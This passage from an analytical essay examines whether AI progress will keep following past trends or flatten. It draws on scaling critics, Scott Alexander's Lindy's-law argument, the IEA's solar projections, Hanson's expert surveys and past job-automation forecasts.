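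All these estimates concern inputs, but capability also depends on methods. Developers could keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation after spending levels off. To show that capability will grow more slowly, a critic has to argue that better methods will not make up for the slower growth in inputs.

### Who thinks scaling is running out

Ilya Sutskever, who has done as much as almost anyone to make neural networks larger, built AlexNet with Hinton and another student in 2012 and later co-founded OpenAI. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has not released a product. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because more data and computation reliably gave better results, which made it a low-risk investment. But the data is finite, and he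 doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

Sutskever thinks current methods will go some distance and then "peter out" without producing a system that learns as well as a person, mainly because models generalise much worse than people do. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. Another student does almost as well after 100 hours, and most people would expect that student to have the better career.

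Three days after the interview was published, Sutskever clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements and would not stall, although "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). He therefore expects current methods to fall short of human-like learning, but does not claim that progress has already begun to flatten. He has not given up on scale either. In July 2026 his company made a deal with the chip maker Nvidia for about ten times as much computing power, and he said it had research "worthy of scaling up" (SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026)).

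Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who worked at Google and then led research at the AI company Cohere, goes further in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), arguing that the link between training computation and performance has become unreliable. Her evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion adjustable values, does better than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. She attributes much recent progress to techniques that need little extra training computation, such as training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. She also points out that scaling laws reliably predict only how well a model predicts text during training, and that its results on practical tasks are more erratic.

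These comparisons show that developers have learned to get better results with less computation, but a larger model built with the newer methods might do better still. If techniques that need little computation produced much of the recent progress, then progress depends less on computation than look-back forecasters often assume, and could continue after scaling slows. Hooker's evidence therefore weakens the case for building ever larger models more than the case for expecting another decade of large changes.

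By early 2026 Hooker was making the stronger claim that scaling had already stopped working. "Scaling laws are broken now," she said in The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans*. She told another newspaper that the transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models, was "saturated" (Hindustan Times' *Firms need to move to adaptive, energy-efficient AI models*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from the same month as the first of these interviews, is more cautious. It describes scaling laws as regularities that have held across a millionfold range of model sizes but could break down beyond it. It gives GPT-4.5 as an example of a disappointment. OpenAI withdrew that model even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted, an improvement that may not have been worth the cost.

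Hooker also forecast in February 2026 that no leading developer would quadruple the size of its model in the next year (Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.'s Conventional Wisdom* (2026)). This will be hard to check because leading developers rarely publish model sizes. She made the forecast while announcing $50 million in funding for her new company, Adaption Labs, which is betting on models that keep learning as people use them. Sutskever's company is also betting on a different approach from its larger rivals. Their financial interests don't make either of them wrong, and companies that have spent billions on scaling have the opposite interest.

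The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued that anyone could see the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-4, but that detecting the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took careful measurement, according to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. This would be weak evidence that flattening has begun, because people notice an improvement only if they give a model tasks that the previous one failed, and models fail fewer everyday tasks as they improve.

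Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that scaling language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI. A 2026 survey of such views, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. The critics mostly share a belief that human intelligence depends on something current methods cannot reproduce at any scale. If they are right, current methods have a ceiling, but this belief alone is not enough to predict when progress will reach it.

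### Which look-back forecasts the objection weakens

The argument from one-time gains is most damaging to the size reading, which assumes that the causes of past progress will persist. Anyone defending that reading has to identify which gains cannot recur and say what will replace them.

The trend reading has the same weakness, but it matters less over short periods because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling stays close to an exponential over that time. METR's trend could therefore be a good guide to the next two years even if it is a poor guide to 2036.

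The S-curve objection barely weakens the surprise reading, which would fail only if progress flattened so soon that few new abilities appeared. Anyone who forecasts that must also explain how they can tell in 2026 where AI's limit is, when well-informed people in 2016 could not tell what it would do within ten years. Sutskever does not claim such foresight. In the same interview in which he said current methods would peter out, he estimated that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away.

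## The reply that a limit exists but its date is unknown

The blogger Scott Alexander accepts that AI progress will flatten one day, but denies that this helps much in predicting the next few years. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), he complains that critics tend to place the limit just after the latest data point.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will reach its limit is to understand the process behind it, as epidemiologists can with a disease. Forecasters only partly understand the process behind AI progress. They are unsure how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and nobody can say why scaling laws hold or whether they might stop holding.

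### Forecasts of flattening that came too early

Alexander supports his argument with three groups of forecasters who predicted that a trend would level off sooner than it did. One is the Wharton team that fitted flattening curves to METR's data. The other two were forecasting trends unrelated to AI.

Alexander writes that in countries where birth rates were falling steadily, the United Nations kept predicting that the fall would slow down, and the rates kept falling as before. He thinks the decline may have ended in South Korea in 2025, but it was continuing in Colombia and Chile. Demographers have always known that a birth rate can't go below zero, but this didn't help them predict when the decline would end, because it can stop at any level above zero. The example is weaker evidence about forecasters in general. Alexander doesn't count the countries where birth rates levelled off as the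 UN expected, so his example can't show how often the UN was wrong.

His other case is solar power, which has a much more detailed record. For years the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has plotted the solar capacity that the world installs each year against the projections in the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual report. (Alexander mistakenly attributes the projections to a "World Energy Organization".) Actual installations climb steeply, while each projection starts at the latest figure and stays roughly flat.

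Other sources confirm that the projections were far too low. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that between 1998 and 2010 the IEA predicted that solar capacity would grow by 16% to 32% a year, but growth averaged 38%. Over ten years, growth of 19% a year multiplies capacity by 5.7, while growth of 38% multiplies it by 25. The 2010 *Outlook* implied about 85 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity worldwide in 2017, but DW put the actual figure at about 400 GW. Even Greenpeace, which had no reason to play solar down, published scenarios that were too low.

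The IEA did not learn much from these errors. Its 2018 *Outlook* included a baseline scenario in which yearly solar installations declined steadily until 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported. The world installed about 99 GW in 2017 and more than six times as much in 2025.

The IEA's flat forecasts of solar installations came from a scenario in which governments keep their present policies and renew them when they expire, as the energy researcher Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. They did not come, as Alexander imagines, from analysts looking at a big year for solar and deciding that growth would probably level off. The IEA seems to have assumed that policy was the main cause of growth, so constant policy meant constant installations. Koomey found this inconsistent because the cost of solar panels had historically fallen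 by 20% to 25% each time cumulative production doubled. Even two decades of flat installations would have made panels much cheaper, which should have attracted more buyers.

The solar case therefore supports a slightly different conclusion from the one Alexander draws. The IEA's detailed model of the energy system was wrong about what drove growth. Someone who ignored the causes and extended the past growth rate would have made better forecasts for most of two decades.

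### Solar installations in 2026

The same record contains a trend that ended when forecasters expected it to continue. Alexander writes that the amount of solar power installed "grows at the same rate" every year, but this was no longer true by the time he published. Growth in yearly installations had fallen from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

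Then installations began to shrink. On 30 November 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast that the world would install 556 GW of solar in 2026, down 15% from the 655 GW it counted for 2025. pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) notes that the firm had expected 753 GW as recently as the first quarter of 2025. A forecaster who had extended the 32% growth of 2024 would have expected more than 1,000 GW. Most analysts had guessed too low for nearly two decades, but BloombergNEF wrote that in 2026 forecasts proved "too optimistic", according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

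China accounts for most of the fall. In June 2025 it stopped paying new solar and wind farms a fixed price and made developers compete in auctions and sell their power on the open market. In provinces with a lot of solar power, midday prices collapsed, and developers put off projects that would no longer earn enough. Chinese installations in the first nine months of 2026 were 55% lower than a year earlier, according to Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026).

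Analysts disagree about whether this is a plateau. BloombergNEF describes major markets as saturated, with grid operators switching solar farms off more often and solar power selling for less. According to pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026), the industry association SolarPower Europe warned in June against mistaking the decline for a structural slowdown, and the analytics firm GlobalData blames policy changes in a few large markets. The IEA and BloombergNEF both expect growth to resume in 2027, but slowly. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that they forecast yearly installations of 632 GW and 658 GW, respectively, in 2030, about the same as in 2025.

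Total solar capacity is still rising, since the world adds panels far faster than it retires them, and it passed 3,000 GW in early 2026. A logistic curve rises fastest at its inflection point, halfway to its ceiling. If capacity followed such a curve and installations peaked in 2025, the ceiling would be about 6,000 GW, yet SolarPower Europe's medium scenario has capacity reaching 6,600 GW by the end of the decade. So even after yearly installations have fallen, nobody can say with confidence where the inflection point is.

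Alexander's main point still holds. Anyone who had predicted a plateau in 2010 would have been wrong for 15 years, and growth finally stalled at a level more than 60 times the yearly figure in the 2010 *Outlook*. But people who had learned from those mistakes and expected growth to continue were also wrong when it stalled.

### How often forecasters call the end too early

Alexander picked his cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they show that people sometimes predict flattening too early, but not how often. To find that out, a researcher would have to collect forecasts of flattening without knowing how they had turned out, then count how many were right and how many were wrong.

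The IEA's record gives some idea of what a fuller count might look like. pv magazine describes a study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which found that projections of solar were far too low but projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. Few people share charts of the accurate projections. DW reports that critics also accuse the agency of assuming unrealistically high growth in nuclear power, which would be the opposite of its error on solar.

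The many lines on Hoekstra's chart also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Koomey observes that the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest data but hardly changed the shape of the projection. The projections therefore repeat the same mistaken assumption, which makes them closer to one failed forecast than to a dozen separate ones.

### Lindy's law

For a process that forecasters don't understand at all, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that it will last about as long again as it already has. He gives the example of a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and reads that one last erupted 10 minutes ago. The visitor should expect another eruption fairly soon. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence, because the visitor would have arrived in the last tiny fraction of the wait.

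The formula follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment. Suppose a trend has lasted t years and will last T years in total. The fraction of its life that is over, t/T, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which means that the fraction is no greater than t/(t + s). The chance of this is:

P(at least s more years) = t / (t + s)

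When s equals t the chance is 50%, so the median forecast is that the trend will last as long again.

Alexander dates the current trend in AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or about 22%. He doesn't give a figure for a decade, but by the same formula, the chance that the trend lasts another ten years is 7/17, or about 41%.

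By this rule, a ten-year forecast that extends the present trend is more likely to fail than succeed. But even if the trend ended at the median date, a great deal would change first. If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months for another seven years, it would double 12 times and grow about 4,000-fold.

Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median under his formula. The average is infinite, because the formula gives so much weight to very long durations. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, uses a version of the rule in which the average remaining life is proportional to the present age, which requires long lifetimes to be rarer. If the two are equal, the chance that a trend of age t lasts s more years becomes the square of t/(t + s). This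 version sounds almost the same as Alexander's but gives a very different forecast: a seven-year-old trend would have only a 17% chance of lasting another decade, and a 40% chance of ending within two years.

### The choice of starting date

The result also depends on the start date the forecaster chooses for the trend. If it began with AlexNet in 2012, it is 14 years old. The chance that it lasts another decade then rises to 14/24, or about 58%, and the look-back forecast becomes more likely than not to succeed.

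Alexander calls the usual date of 2019 somewhat arbitrary, and his list of landmarks in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* includes several alternatives. The table applies the formula to them as of 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age in years | Chance it ends within two years | Chance it lasts ten more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 | 11% | 62% |
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 | 13% | 58% |
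| 2017, the transformer | 9 | 18% | 47% |
| 2019, the usual start of the scaling era | 7 | 22% | 41% |
| 2022, chatbots trained on human feedback | 4 | 33% | 29% |
| 2024, reasoning training | 2 | 50% | 17% |

Each of these dates marks the start of a different trend, so none of them is wrong. 2019 is a natural choice for METR's time horizon because the measurements begin with GPT-2. Someone who thinks recent progress depends mostly on reasoning training would choose 2024, and someone who thinks researchers will keep replacing methods as they stop producing gains would choose 2010 or 2012. A forecaster needs a view about what causes progress to choose among these dates, but Lindy's law is supposed to work without one.

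### Whether the rule applies to trends

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the same formula in 1993 and applied it to subjects ranging from Broadway plays to the human species. Its most persistent critic, the physicist Carlton Caves, accepts in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that something observed at a random moment is equally likely to be in the first or second half of its life. But he argues that this holds only while the observer doesn't know its age. Once she does, her forecast should depend on how long things of that kind usually last.

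In 1999, to illustrate the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves chose the six dogs older than ten and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would die before reaching twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By his own rule, Gott should have expected to gain $3,000 in total, but he declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

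Caves accepts Lindy's law as the best available guide when nobody can identify any time scale for the process. For dogs the time scale is obvious. AI has less exact ones, such as the time it takes to build a data centre and the number of years for which developers can keep multiplying their spending. *Slowdown After 2028* used the second to estimate when growth in training computation would slow. Anyone who finds such estimates at all credible has a better starting point than Lindy's law. Alexander largely agrees, since he offers the rule only to people who distrust the forecasters who study these dynamics. He also reports that those forecasters expect scaling to continue at its current rate for another few years.

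Caves's earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), shows that the rule also requires the risk of ending to be inversely proportional to age. A seven-year-old trend would have about a one-in-seven chance of ending each year, and a 14-year-old trend about one in 14. This is plausible for a classic book, because each generation of readers is evidence that the next will like it. It is less plausible for growth that depends on ever larger inputs. Each tenfold increase in training computation costs more than the one before unless computing becomes much cheaper, so the risk could rise with age, as a dog's risk of dying does. But AI researchers have repeatedly found new methods when old ones faltered, and a long record of doing so is some reason to expect more.

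People also may not encounter trends at random moments. A trend attracts attention once it has grown large, and when GPT-2 appeared, few people asked how long AI progress would last. If people tend to start asking late in a trend's life, the formula will overestimate how much of the trend remains.

It can also be hard to say when a trend has ended. Solar growth slowed over several years before installations fell, so a forecaster could date its end to 2024, 2025 or 2026, whereas a dog's death has a clear date. The same problem would arise if the doubling time of METR's time horizon lengthened from seven months to ten. An acceleration would also count as an end, because Alexander applies the rule to the time before a trend "changes shape". His 22% is therefore the chance of any large change within two years, and the chance of a plateau should be lower.

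Even where the rule applies, its forecasts are imprecise. Gott preferred to give ranges with 95% confidence, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For a seven-year-old trend, that means between about nine weeks and 273 years more.

### Who owes a model

Alexander uses Lindy's law mainly to put the burden of proof on critics. If someone claims that AI will never reach a particular alarming level, he asks whether they have a model of AI progress. If they do, he expects them to have estimated data centre growth and the speed of algorithmic progress, and to be able to say where earlier models went wrong. His example is the AI Futures Timeline Model, from the group with which he wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. If they have no model, he asks why they don't start from Lindy's law.

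A sceptic can reply that people who extend the curve also need a model, because their forecast depends on an assumption about what causes progress. If critics have to explain what will stop AI progress, enthusiasts should have to explain who will pay for the next thousandfold increase in computation, or what will drive progress instead.

Lindy's law itself supports the sceptic here. With a start date of 2019, it gives a 22% chance that the trend ends by 2028 and a 41% chance that it continues to 2036. A critic who is confident of a plateau by 2028 and an enthusiast who is confident that the trend will continue to 2036 both need evidence to justify probabilities far above these defaults.

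Alexander's argument is stronger against people who say there is no need to worry. A 41% chance that progress will continue is easily enough to argue for preparing, but a critic who reassures the public that AI will not reach a dangerous level has to be confident that progress will stop first. The critic needs more evidence because that is a stronger claim, regardless of the curve's shape.

Having a model is not enough either, as the IEA's long run of solar projections shows. The IEA's model limited growth because of a general assumption about policy. BloombergNEF's analysts, by contrast, could point to a specific change that had already happened, China's pricing reform. In December 2025, six months after the reform, they forecast 649 GW of solar installations for 2026, which was still too high but far closer than extending the growth of earlier years would have been. A critic of AI forecasts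 who can identify a cause that specific has a much stronger case than one who points out only that all growth ends.

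## How well has looking back worked as a forecast?

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson looked back over 20 years of AI research and concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He had worked in the field from 1985 to 1993 and had just presented a paper at one of its conferences. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that wrote a sentence about a short video. Human judges thought that 26.7% of the sentences were true and that 7.9% described an important event in the video. Hanson called this steady progress on a very hard problem.

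He guessed that researchers in his own area, the use of probability in AI, had covered 5% to 10% of the distance between their starting point 20 years earlier and human-level ability. He had not noticed any acceleration. A few other people at the conference with 20 years in the field roughly agreed. If researchers cover a share f of the distance in T years and continue at the same speed, the time they still need is:

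T · (1 - f) / f

With T at 20 years, this gives 180 years for a share of 10% and 380 years for a share of 5%.

Hanson kept putting the question to specialists until 2017. He wanted them to judge each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because a field redefined around its later successes can seem to have made great progress. Claire Cardie estimated 20% for natural language processing, Melanie Mitchell 5% for analogical reasoning, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. Two specialists said programs for constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that obey a set of rules) had already reached human level 20 years earlier.

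If progress continued at a constant speed, Cardie's 2013 estimate would put language processing a third of the way to human level in 2026. That looks far too low for models that can answer questions on any subject like a mediocre expert. The estimates did put language well ahead of grasping, which is still true, but one correct comparison is little evidence that specialists can rank fields reliably.

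### How one method gives both long and short forecasts

Hanson measured progress as a share of the distance to human-level ability, so the specialists he asked had to judge how much was still missing, which nobody can measure, as well as how far their field had come. A forecaster who extends the trend in METR's time horizon only has to know how far models have come.

Assuming constant speed makes an even bigger difference. The table shows how many more years researchers would need if their speed had been doubling at regular intervals for the past 20 years and kept doubling at that rate.

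| Share covered in 20 years | Constant speed | Speed doubles every 10 years | Speed doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 | 39 | 21 |
| 10% | 180 | 30 | 16 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 | 11 |

A specialist who answers 5% could therefore be implying 380 years or 21. Hanson asked about acceleration, heard at first that there had been none, and limited his conclusion to "current rates of progress". But acceleration can be hard to notice early on. If speed doubles every ten years, two-thirds of the progress in a 20-year period falls in the second half, and a specialist who sees only 5% in total might miss the difference. By 2016 some answers had changed. Henry Kautz, for example, reported noticeable acceleration in language over the previous five years.

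In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares their answers with those Hanson collected by projecting both forward at a constant rate of progress. Hanson's sample of about 15 people gives a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI, while the 107 usable answers from 2016 give 36 years.

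Much of the gap seems to come from how long respondents had worked in their field. Hanson asked only people with at least 20 years in theirs. In the 2016 survey, answers from researchers with less than ten years' experience imply that human level is 24 years away. The figure is 86 years for those with at least ten years' experience and 142 for those with at least 20, although only eight people were in this last group. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, so that newcomers had seen little except the fast part. Newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen. The answers were also rough. People who answered for machine learning as a whole implied an earlier date than people who answered for one part of it, though the whole should not reach human level before its parts.

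Asking researchers directly for a date has not been more reliable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. For automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, the 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues did not repeat Hanson's question about distance, but most respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it.

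### Forecasts from 1996, 2006 and 2016

Another test is to apply the size reading at past dates and compare each forecast with what happened over the next decade. Three cases from a single history can illustrate how the method behaves, but they can't establish how often it succeeds.

Jeff Dean, who later led Google's AI research, wrote his 1990 undergraduate thesis on training neural networks with many processors at once. In his 2021 essay *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, he recalls that the networks of that time did well on toy problems but produced nothing interesting on real ones, and that they fell out of favour in the 1990s. A forecaster looking back from 1996 would have seen little change and expected little more change by 2006. That forecast would have been about right, since Dean dates the revival of neural networks to about 2008.

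In 2006 the same reasoning would again have led to a forecast of little change, but this time the forecast would have been badly wrong. By 2012 AlexNet had transformed image recognition, and a Google network had learned to detect cats in YouTube videos without being trained on images labeled as cats. By 2016 AlphaGo had beaten a world champion at Go.

A forecaster in 2016 who looked back ten years would have seen neural networks go from toy problems to recognising speech and photographs. She would have expected another change of that size by 2026, and she would have been right. But if she had expected the change to be more and better recognition, as a reader of Ng's article might have, she would have missed programs that write, draw and do mathematics.

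The forecast from 2006 failed because the pace changed. The size reading cannot predict such a change because it assumes that the next decade will resemble the last. Someone who studied the inputs instead of the results might have done better. Two researchers had already reported in 2004 that a graphics chip could run a neural network nearly 20 times faster, and another team reported speed-ups of up to 72.6 times in 2008.

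These cases also provide almost no evidence about the S-curve objection. Critics expect a slow decade to follow a fast one, and only the 2016 forecast started from a fast decade. Older approaches to AI had such reversals. Rule-based expert systems, for example, became popular and then fell out of favor before neural networks revived. Dean's essay is also a recollection, written when he already knew that neural networks would succeed, and a text from 1996 might have described their prospects differently.

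### Forecasts that extended the AI of the day

Erdil argues that people who extrapolate tend to imagine future AI as present AI with a slightly wider reach. One of his examples is *The Future of Employment*, in which Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated which jobs computers could take over. They wrote that the tasks computers can perform ultimately depend on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Language models now do many tasks for which nobody could write such rules.

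That sentence makes Frey and Osborne sound more naive than they were. They went on to say that computers were no longer confined to rule-based tasks and were spreading wherever enough data existed. They pointed out that economists writing in 2003 had cited driving through city traffic and reading handwriting on a cheque as tasks that do not follow explicit rules. Ten years later, computers could do much of both. Frey and Osborne even expected algorithms to learn to write programs from large collections of code, and eventually do it better than people.

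Frey and Osborne's main mistake was in their list of remaining obstacles: creativity, social intelligence, and perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings. They thought computers were unlikely to take over highly creative jobs in the coming decades. In a 2023 reappraisal, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they recalled that they had rated journalists, software engineers and art directors as low risk. By then models were writing essays and code, and image generators were producing pictures that a company might otherwise have bought from a designer. Handling objects has proved a more lasting obstacle. The ratings concerned whole jobs, so some may still prove right even though AI can now do many of the tasks involved.

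In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne made a new forecast of the same kind, suggesting that the language models of 2023 might already be close to their upper limit. They reasoned that developers had used so much text that much larger training sets seemed doubtful, and that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, with no proven way to earn the money back. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, partly because companies found the money and partly because of reasoning training. The forecast would have been a poor basis for planning for 2026, even if Frey and Osborne meant it to cover only models built the way GPT-4 was.

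Erdil's next example is the idea that AI systems are "prediction machines", from a book by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. Between 2012 and 2019 the most successful systems used supervised learning to predict a label from an input, and the book treated AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. Erdil thinks generative AI overturned this view. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) disagree in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*, arguing that tools that write and draw still work by prediction.

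They have a point, since a language model produces text by predicting the next word. But if "prediction" includes writing a computer program, the term fits almost any ability and is little help in forecasting the next one. A manager who read the book in 2018 would have looked for decisions that depend on a forecast, such as whether a payment is fraudulent. She would have had no particular reason to expect a program that could write her software.

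### Acemoglu's estimate for the economy

Erdil also criticises a ten-year forecast that Daron Acemoglu published in 2024. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won a Nobel Prize that year, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the calculation:

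TFP gain = 20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66%

AI could affect tasks that account for 20% of GDP, and companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of the total. Multiplying that 4.6% by the average saving on each automated task (27%) and by labour's share of the value produced (53.5%) gives a gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. Erdil reconstructs the calculation with rounder figures and gets about 0.8%.

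Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for a technology that is like the language models of the time "but better". He objects that the 20% comes from a 2023 study of tasks language models could affect, whereas ten years later AI will do tasks that it could not do in 2023.

This objection alone cannot justify a large estimate. Even if AI could affect every task in the economy, the gain would be only 3.3% if the other three inputs stayed the same. Someone who expects much more must also argue that companies will automate a larger share of tasks or save more on each one. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used higher values for all four inputs and got 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. In 2026 Anton Korinek and colleagues used a similar formula for three scenarios and got gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% by 2030.

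In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks in the near term, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon* quotes him calling his figure "no more than a guesstimate", but he added that he had allowed for how AI might develop in the second half of the 2020s. So he expects AI to improve, though by much less than Erdil does.

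Acemoglu's original forecast runs until 2034, and nothing so far contradicts it. Four economists at the US Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity growth still appeared small, and they attribute the recent rise in productivity to factors that were present before generative AI spread. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson gives AI some of the credit for US productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. But The Decoder notes in *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* that spending on data centres could explain much of the economic growth behind that figure. Erdil could be right about AI's future abilities and Acemoglu right about productivity if companies take long enough to make use of AI.

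### Radiologists and driverless cars

Other forecasters have expected too much. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Networks had just become very good at recognising images, and reading a scan looks like the same kind of task. But the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, rose from about 260 in 2016 to more than 400 by 2025, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Its radiology department also uses more than 250 AI models, including one that measures kidney volume, which staff used to do by hand. Hinton now says he thought too narrowly about image analysis and was wrong about the timing, but right about the general direction.

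Hinton was close to right about the narrow ability he projected for AI, but he also drew a conclusion from it about a whole occupation. In 2021, five years after the forecast, Dean wrote that deep-learning systems could detect lung cancer at least as well as trained radiologists. But finding one disease on a scan is only part of a radiologist's job, and the head of radiology at the Mayo Clinic says AI cannot replace the clinical judgement that individual cases require.

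Driverless cars have also taken longer than many people expected. In 2013 Frey and Osborne wrote that algorithms were potentially safer drivers than people, and that farm vehicles and forklifts could be automated almost immediately. Ten years later they found that companies had mostly confined autonomous vehicles to structured places such as harbours, mines and warehouses.

Gwern forecast in 2022 that driverless cars would make no major progress over the next two years, even if other robots began to work well. A car cannot run the largest models on board, and it needs extreme reliability. The companies were also averse to risk and had invested heavily in their existing hardware and software. A chart of what the best models can do would not show any of these obstacles.

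Thirteen years after Frey and Osborne's paper, driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but most cars still have human drivers.

### Reasoning from the brain instead

Erdil still thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable way to forecast progress on tasks that AI can already do with some competence. For tasks that AI cannot do at all, there is no useful trend to extrapolate. If every model scores close to zero on a test, a straight line through the scores could put success decades or centuries away, but scores on past tests have not followed straight lines.

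For these tasks, he starts from his comparison with the brain, which suggests that developers mainly lack a good enough learning algorithm. He adds that the algorithm cannot be extremely complicated, because the human genome has to specify it, which limits it to far less than 100 megabytes.

The same reasoning suggests which abilities AI will gain first. Evolution has had far longer to refine perception and movement than scientific reasoning, so people's algorithms for walking across a cluttered room are probably much more efficient than their algorithms for science. Erdil therefore expects AI to catch up with people sooner in science than in perception and movement, whereas the study behind Acemoglu's 20% treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would be hard to automate. Slow progress in driverless cars and robotic grasping and rapid progress in mathematics and programming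 both fit Erdil's ordering.

The method is weaker at predicting dates, because it still depends on looking back. Erdil's assumption that developers' total computation will grow a thousandfold by 2030 is a projection of past growth. He is unsure how much they have used so far, and gives a range from 10^26 to 10^30 operations. His 20% chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 uses the upper end. The lower end leaves 19 factors of ten to search instead of 15, which reduces the chance to 16%.

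Dean's experience shows how wrong an estimate of the required computing power can be. He was right in 1990 that neural networks needed more, but he thought 64 processors instead of one would let them solve more interesting problems. They turned out to need about a million times the computing power of 1990 machines, or 20 doublings instead of six. Someone who shares Erdil's view of the brain can also expect a long wait for human-level AI. Erdil himself has argued that it is several decades away, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

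### Abilities, dates and surprises

Forecasters do better over a single year, at least when someone else has chosen the measure. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 people forecast AI's best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their median forecast was too high for one programming benchmark (88%, against a result of 81%) and too low for a cybersecurity benchmark (62%, against a result of 82%).

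The same people were much less accurate about revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had projected from earlier figures that revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew almost fivefold. Most of them expected very rapid progress in AI, so scepticism does not explain the error.

Forecasting is harder when it includes which abilities AI will gain, even over two years. In his 2022 forecasts, Gwern correctly expected someone to build a good music generator. He also expected the large technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. ChatGPT's success soon pushed them to do so, and he later called this his most important wrong prediction. He had also written that at least one development would probably surprise everyone, and tentatively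 guessed that it would be in mathematics. He now thinks it was ChatGPT.

Looking back ten years has been better at warning of surprises than at predicting which abilities would arrive or when. In 2016, people who looked back had good reason to expect another decade of surprises, and they got one. But Ng's list of abilities and Hinton's prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years were poor guides to what followed. Even the warning depends on the previous decade. In 2006, after ten quiet years, a forecaster using this method would have had no reason to expect surprises.

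## Can the data tell an exponential from an S-curve?

On a logarithmic chart, an exponential is a straight line, and a logistic curve before its inflection point is almost straight, with a slight bend. To tell them apart, a forecaster has to detect that bend in rough measurements. METR's time horizon is a good measure to test because it has no maximum score and its record goes back to 2019.

### Why early measurements cannot locate a ceiling

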